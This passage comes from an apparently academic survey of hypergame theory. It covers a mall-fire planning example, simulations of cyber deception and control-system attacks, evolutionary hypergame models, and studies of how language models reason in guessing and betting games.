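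*Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies* (Vane, 2005) applies the method to a shopping mall fire that may be a trap for responders. Planners compare five responses against four possibilities: a fire alone, or a fire with an ambush, a bomber or both. They estimate what each of several kinds of attacker, such as a lone actor or an organised cell, would do. All the numbers are illustrative.

Three of the five responses drop out, because sending firefighters cautiously with police and a SWAT team does at least as well in every column. That leaves two:

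| | Only a fire | Ambush | Bomber | Both | Average at first | Average after reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters rush in** | −1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −2.24 | −1.98 |
| **Cautious, with police and SWAT** | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.10 | −2.01 |

At first the planners put the chance of an ordinary fire at 69%. Caution has the better average and the better worst case, so it wins for every value of g up to and including 1. Vane then supposes that mall guards and cameras provide more information, which raises that chance to 75.5%. Rushing in now has a slightly better average, but its worst case is still −5, compared with −3 for caution. Rushing in is therefore the better choice only if g is below about 0.015, which means a commander would have to be almost certain of the situation to send the firefighters straight in.

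Vane's method brings back the probabilities that Bennett had wanted to avoid, and adds g, which is at least as hard to estimate. Vane therefore plots each plan's value for every g from 0 to 1, so that a planner can see whether the choice depends on g. The choice doesn't depend on g in the first version of the mall fire, and in the second it does only at one extreme.

### Simulated attacks on computers

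In *Defensive Deception in a Hypergame*, Dixit, Cho and colleagues simulate a patient, well-organised attacker in a computer network. The attacker can scout the network, deliver malicious software, hide, or exploit what it has found. The defender can issue real or fake software patches, keep changing the system's configuration, or look for intruders. Each side chooses according to its own view of the game.

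The simulations cover three versions of the game. In the first, neither side learns about the other's strategy; in the second, both can learn; and in the third, both have perfect information. The measures include how often attacks succeed and how long the system lasts. Learning helped the defender more than the attacker, because the defender's deception kept the attacker uncertain and led it to poor choices. Deception was most useful when uncertainty was high and neither side learned. Attackers then spent heavily on strategies that failed.

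The comparison shows the effect of information within the model, but it provides little evidence about whether a defender should reason with hypergames. To test that, Dixit and colleagues would have needed a second defender with the same limited information and an ordinary Bayesian model. The simulated attacker also reacts to uncertainty in the way its programmers chose. The human testers in the Tularosa study didn't benefit from a warning about deception, which a modeller would have had trouble predicting.

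In another kind of attack, the intruder deceives whoever controls a machine instead of attacking the machine directly. Stuxnet, the malicious program identified in 2010 that damaged uranium enrichment equipment, fed false data to the control system to hide what it was doing. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) models attacks of this type. A controller chooses settings that minimise a cost function while staying within certain limits. The attacker can distort the controller's view of the cost function or the limits, but only by a fixed amount. In the basic version of the model, the controller does not know that the attacker exists.

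They find that distorting the limits can do more damage than distorting the costs. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a plant runs best at an output of 12, its cost is the square of its distance from 12, and its safety limit is 10. The controller runs it at 10, for a cost of 4. If the attacker makes 11 or 13 look like the best output, the controller still runs the plant at 10. If the attacker makes the limit look like 9, the controller lowers the output to 9, which raises the cost from 4 to 9.

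Such a false limit may also be hard to notice. Bakker and colleagues point out that when the attacker makes a limit look tighter than it is, the controller's perceived cost equals the true cost. The plant performs as expected, so the misperception can survive as Sasaki and Kijima describe. An attacker who wants to break the plant would instead make the limit look looser.

A controller who suspects an attack can work out how the attacker would have distorted the data and correct for it. An attacker who expects the correction can plan for it, a move Bakker and colleagues call a "double bluff". Each step adds a level to the hypergame.

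Many of the cybersecurity papers in the survey model the conflict as a hypergame on a graph, a network of states and moves, and search it for deceptive strategies.

### Populations whose members know different actions

Evolutionary game theory studies how successful behaviour spreads through a large population. It usually assumes that everybody can use every action. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. It places 4,900 agents on a square grid, where each repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each. A defector gets 1.02 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors get nothing. An agent can also abstain, which always earns it 0.25.

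Each agent knows only two of the three actions. There are therefore three types: cooperate-or-defect, defect-or-abstain and abstain-or-cooperate. Agents take the first action in their pair with probability ρ and the second with probability 1 − ρ, and ρ is the same for everyone. An agent may copy a neighbour's type, and is more likely to do so if the neighbour earns more. The three types start out equally common, and the result depends on ρ:

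| ρ | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Close to 0** | Cooperate-or-defect agents dominate, and nearly always defect |
| **0.03 to 0.3** | All three types survive |
| **0.3 to 0.4** | Either defect-or-abstain or abstain-or-cooperate takes over |
| **0.4 to 0.95** | Cooperate-or-defect takes over |
| **Close to 1** | Defect-or-abstain agents dominate, and nearly always defect |

Below about 0.4, the types beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Defect-or-abstain replaces cooperate-or-defect, which replaces abstain-or-cooperate, which replaces defect-or-abstain. Between 0.3 and 0.4, this cycle can produce what Jiang and colleagues call "strategy revival", in which abstain-or-cooperate shrinks to a single tiny cluster and then takes over the whole grid. This happens if cooperate-or-defect, the only type that beats it, dies out first. If the cluster disappears first, defect-or-abstain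 wins. The final state of thousands of agents can therefore depend on chance events among a handful of them.

The study also finds that nearly everyone cooperates when ρ is about 0.95. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the cooperate-or-defect type dominates at that value and the model is set up so that its members cooperate 95% of the time. The simulation explains why this type wins at that value of ρ, but the high cooperation doesn't come from its members deciding to cooperate more.

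Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, let the agents choose among the actions they know. From time to time a player considers switching to another known action. If the switch would raise the payoff by Δ, the player makes it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−wΔ)).

w is the "introspection strength". At w = 0 the player switches half the time regardless of payoff, and at high values the player almost always moves towards the better action. Each pair of players continues this form of introspection for a long time. On a slower timescale, sets of known actions spread through the population by a form of social learning if the players who have them earn more.

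In this version a cooperator pays a cost of 1 to give the other player a benefit b, and if either player abstains both get 0.25. These are the average payoffs when b is 2 and two players with the same set meet:

| Actions both players know | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, defect** | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| **Cooperate, abstain** | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| **Defect, abstain** | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

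Pairs of players who can cooperate or defect do worse as they become better at finding their own advantage, because both end up defecting. The same improvement helps pairs who can only cooperate or abstain, because neither player can exploit the other and cooperating has a higher payoff than abstaining. Zhang and colleagues' formula for how often such a pair cooperates simplifies to E/(E + 3), where E = e^(w(b − 1.25)). This equals one quarter when w is zero and approaches 1 as w grows.

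A cooperate-or-abstain player can also protect itself from a defector by abstaining, and does so more reliably as w rises. When the benefit b is 1.9 and w is at least 1.27, two such players earn at least as much from each other as a pure defector earns from one of them. Against a player who can defect or abstain, the threshold for w is 1.37, and it rises to 4.53 if b falls to 1.5. In the full population, sets without cooperation win when w is low, and cooperate-or-abstain takes over when w is high.

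Greater rationality promotes cooperation only where enough players don't know how to defect. It destroys cooperation between players who do know, as the first row of the table shows. This is a reason to qualify Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that greater rationality promotes cooperation. Not knowing how to defect works like the commitments discussed earlier, in which a seller gains by getting rid of the machine that makes shoddy goods.

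Ignorance can be an even greater advantage. When Zhang and colleagues placed players with all seven possible sets of actions on a grid, those who knew only how to cooperate spread at intermediate values of w and took over the whole grid at w = 3. They survived inside clusters of players who could cooperate or abstain, who kept defectors away. Once the defectors had gone, the pure cooperators earned more than the players around them because they never wasted a round by abstaining.

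### When the modeller supplies the misperceptions

In all these simulations, the researchers decided in advance what each player would not know. The simulation then works out the consequences, much as a proof does, but for cases too complicated to solve by hand. This is enough to refute a general claim, as the pure cooperators on Zhang and colleagues' grid do for the claim that players always do better by knowing more actions.

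A simulation can also show where an assumption starts to matter. Measuring g is unnecessary if the same defender's plan is best for every plausible value, but very important if the best plan changes within that range, as it does at 0.015 in the mall fire. In that case, a planner who cannot measure g should probably choose the plan with the better worst case.

But the results depend on rules that the modellers may have chosen for convenience. Zhang and colleagues' players can acquire a new set of actions by copying a successful player, but they never learn an action by having it used against them, as Schipper's players do. A cooperator whom others keep exploiting would surely work out what defecting is. Letting players learn this way would be a simple change to the program and a good test of the result. Each defector would then teach its victims to defect, and the cooperate-or-abstain players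 might lose the ignorance that makes them good partners.

Simulations of this type cannot show how often real people hold the misperceptions they contain. A modeller could instead take the misperceptions from experiments, for example by programming simulated attackers to respond to decoys as the Tularosa testers did. The simulation could then predict what would happen with more decoys or a longer attack, and further experiments could check those predictions.

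### Language models in guessing games

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, are a different sort of simulated player. A researcher can describe a game to one in words and ask what it would do. The researcher does not program its mistakes, so its play can be surprising.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, built players of this kind for a two-player version of the number-guessing game described earlier, with a target of two thirds of the average. With two players the lower number always wins, so no number can beat zero. Each artificial player wrote out its reasoning about the opponent and predicted the opponent's number. The program then counted the layers of belief in that reasoning, such as "my opponent thinks that I will pick 50", recorded them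 as a perceived game, and chose a number.

The usual measure of depth of reasoning in such games starts with a level-zero player who picks 50. Each further level multiplies the number by two thirds, so level one picks about 33 and level two about 22. The human results come from an earlier experiment.

| Player | Average guess | Level implied by the guess | Layers counted in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
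| **Students** | 35.6 | 0.84 | |
| **Professionals** | 27.7 | 1.45 | |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| **GPT-4o** | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

Three of the four models guessed lower on average than the human professionals. None of them ever picked zero, but about 10% of students and 36% of professionals did. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that most discussions of the game in the models' training data were about versions with many players, where zero is a less obvious answer. If so, the models were in effect playing a different game from the one they were given, like Devetag and Warglien's subjects.

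The two measures of depth also disagree. The two Claude models had the same number of layers in their reasoning but guessed quite differently, and GPT-4o guessed lower than GPT-4o-mini even though its reasoning had fewer layers. This is partly because the two-thirds scale was designed for large groups. In a pair, a player's own number has half the weight in the average, so someone who expects the opponent to pick 50 and wants to hit the target exactly should pick 25, not 33.

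Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, tested whether more elaborate artificial players behave more like people. They compared 25 designs in more than 2,000 samples. Some designs made a single request to the language model, while others separated the prediction from the choice. Some gave the player no identity, some a short role such as novice or expert, and some a full biography. Half of the language-model designs also told the player to ask itself what kind of situation this was, what kind of person it was, and what such a person would do.

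More elaborate designs did not consistently make the models play more like humans. The most elaborate one brought Claude 3.5 Haiku to within 0.02 of the average human reasoning level, but the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved further from human behaviour as the designs became more elaborate. Separating prediction from choice had no significant effect.

Even the close match for Haiku is only between averages. The human guesses averaged 29 with a standard deviation of 28, because many people chose zero and others quite high numbers. A simulated population in which everybody picked 29 would match the average but resemble hardly any of these people. Trencsenyi and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions. The need for this is clear from their benchmark, the best-known economic model of learning in games, whose guesses had a standard deviation of only 2.5.

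In both studies, the players in a pair received the same rules. Their perceived games could differ in what each player expected of the other, but neither study deliberately hid a move from one player or gave the two players different payoffs.

### From beliefs to moves

Hypergame analysis assumes that players act sensibly within the game they perceive. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested something close to this assumption on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three language models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In the main game, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked actions with fixed probabilities. The instructions included both sides' payoffs and the history of play, but the model had to infer the opponent's probabilities.

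As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimated the opponent's probabilities from those numbers, and checked it on games not used for the fitting. They call the estimate the model's "internal belief". They also asked each model what it thought the opponent would do. The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tasks across this game, a version of poker and a party game about hidden identities.

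The estimates became less reliable when the task required several steps. With the larger models, they were right about which of two types the opponent was in more than 75% of cases if the types differed only in how often they chose each action. Accuracy fell below 65% if each type also behaved differently in two kinds of round. Over long games, new evidence also changed the estimates less and less, relative to the change that probability theory requires.

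The gap between the models' estimates and their moves was bigger. In about 95% of games, the model would have raised its expected payoff by choosing the best response to its own internal estimate. Llama covered only 34% of the distance between random play and perfect play, but would have covered about 97% if it had acted on its estimates. Some of the failure came simply from the models' preference for any action labelled "A". Writing the estimate into the instructions changed how the models played, but didn't reliably improve their payoffs.

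The formula shows that the information was present in the model and easy to extract, but it doesn't prove that the model used it as a person uses a belief. When Sobotka and colleagues altered a model's internal numbers to push it towards a different estimate, its play in the two-action game moved the expected way in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. So the estimate influenced the choice, but fairly weakly.

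This creates a problem for methods that infer beliefs from moves, such as Trencsenyi's program for explaining the fall of France. An analyst who watched Llama choose badly would look for a mistaken perceived game that made the choice rational, but the model may have estimated its opponent well and failed to act on that estimate.

The best current models have much less of this problem. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games, so that no model can have memorised the answers. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The researchers could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. The five leading models they tested broke even against the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, made choices that lost nothing against the equilibrium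 in 99.1% of its decisions.

They also had models play against simple programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. On five of the games they could score the play from 0, for the worst possible response to the program, to 1, for the best:

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.53 | 0.53 |

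Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models played almost perfectly when given a correct description of their opponent. Llama's score was the same either way, which fits what Sobotka and colleagues found in an earlier Llama model. However, the conditions differed because Sobotka and colleagues told their models to reply with only a single letter, which left no room to work out an answer in writing.

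Shadarevian and colleagues scored nearly 10,000 written explanations of moves by models that had been given no description of their opponents. In games where planning ahead mattered most, more planning in the explanations was associated with better results, but more discussion of the opponent was not. Each match lasted only one deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they had little evidence about whom they were facing.

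The researchers later found that 12 of the tournament's rulebooks misstated when the game deducted a hidden cost. Both players had read the same mistake, so they shared one wrong view of the game rather than holding different ones. When the researchers reran matches with corrected rules, no language model moved by more than one place in the rankings.

Giving the players different rulebooks would be an easy next step, because the program assembles each rulebook from separate descriptions of the game's parts. A researcher could leave one move out of one player's copy and have the two play many deals, remembering what happened in earlier ones. When the opponent first used the missing move, the uninformed player might treat it as an error, decide that the rulebook was incomplete, or start using the move too.
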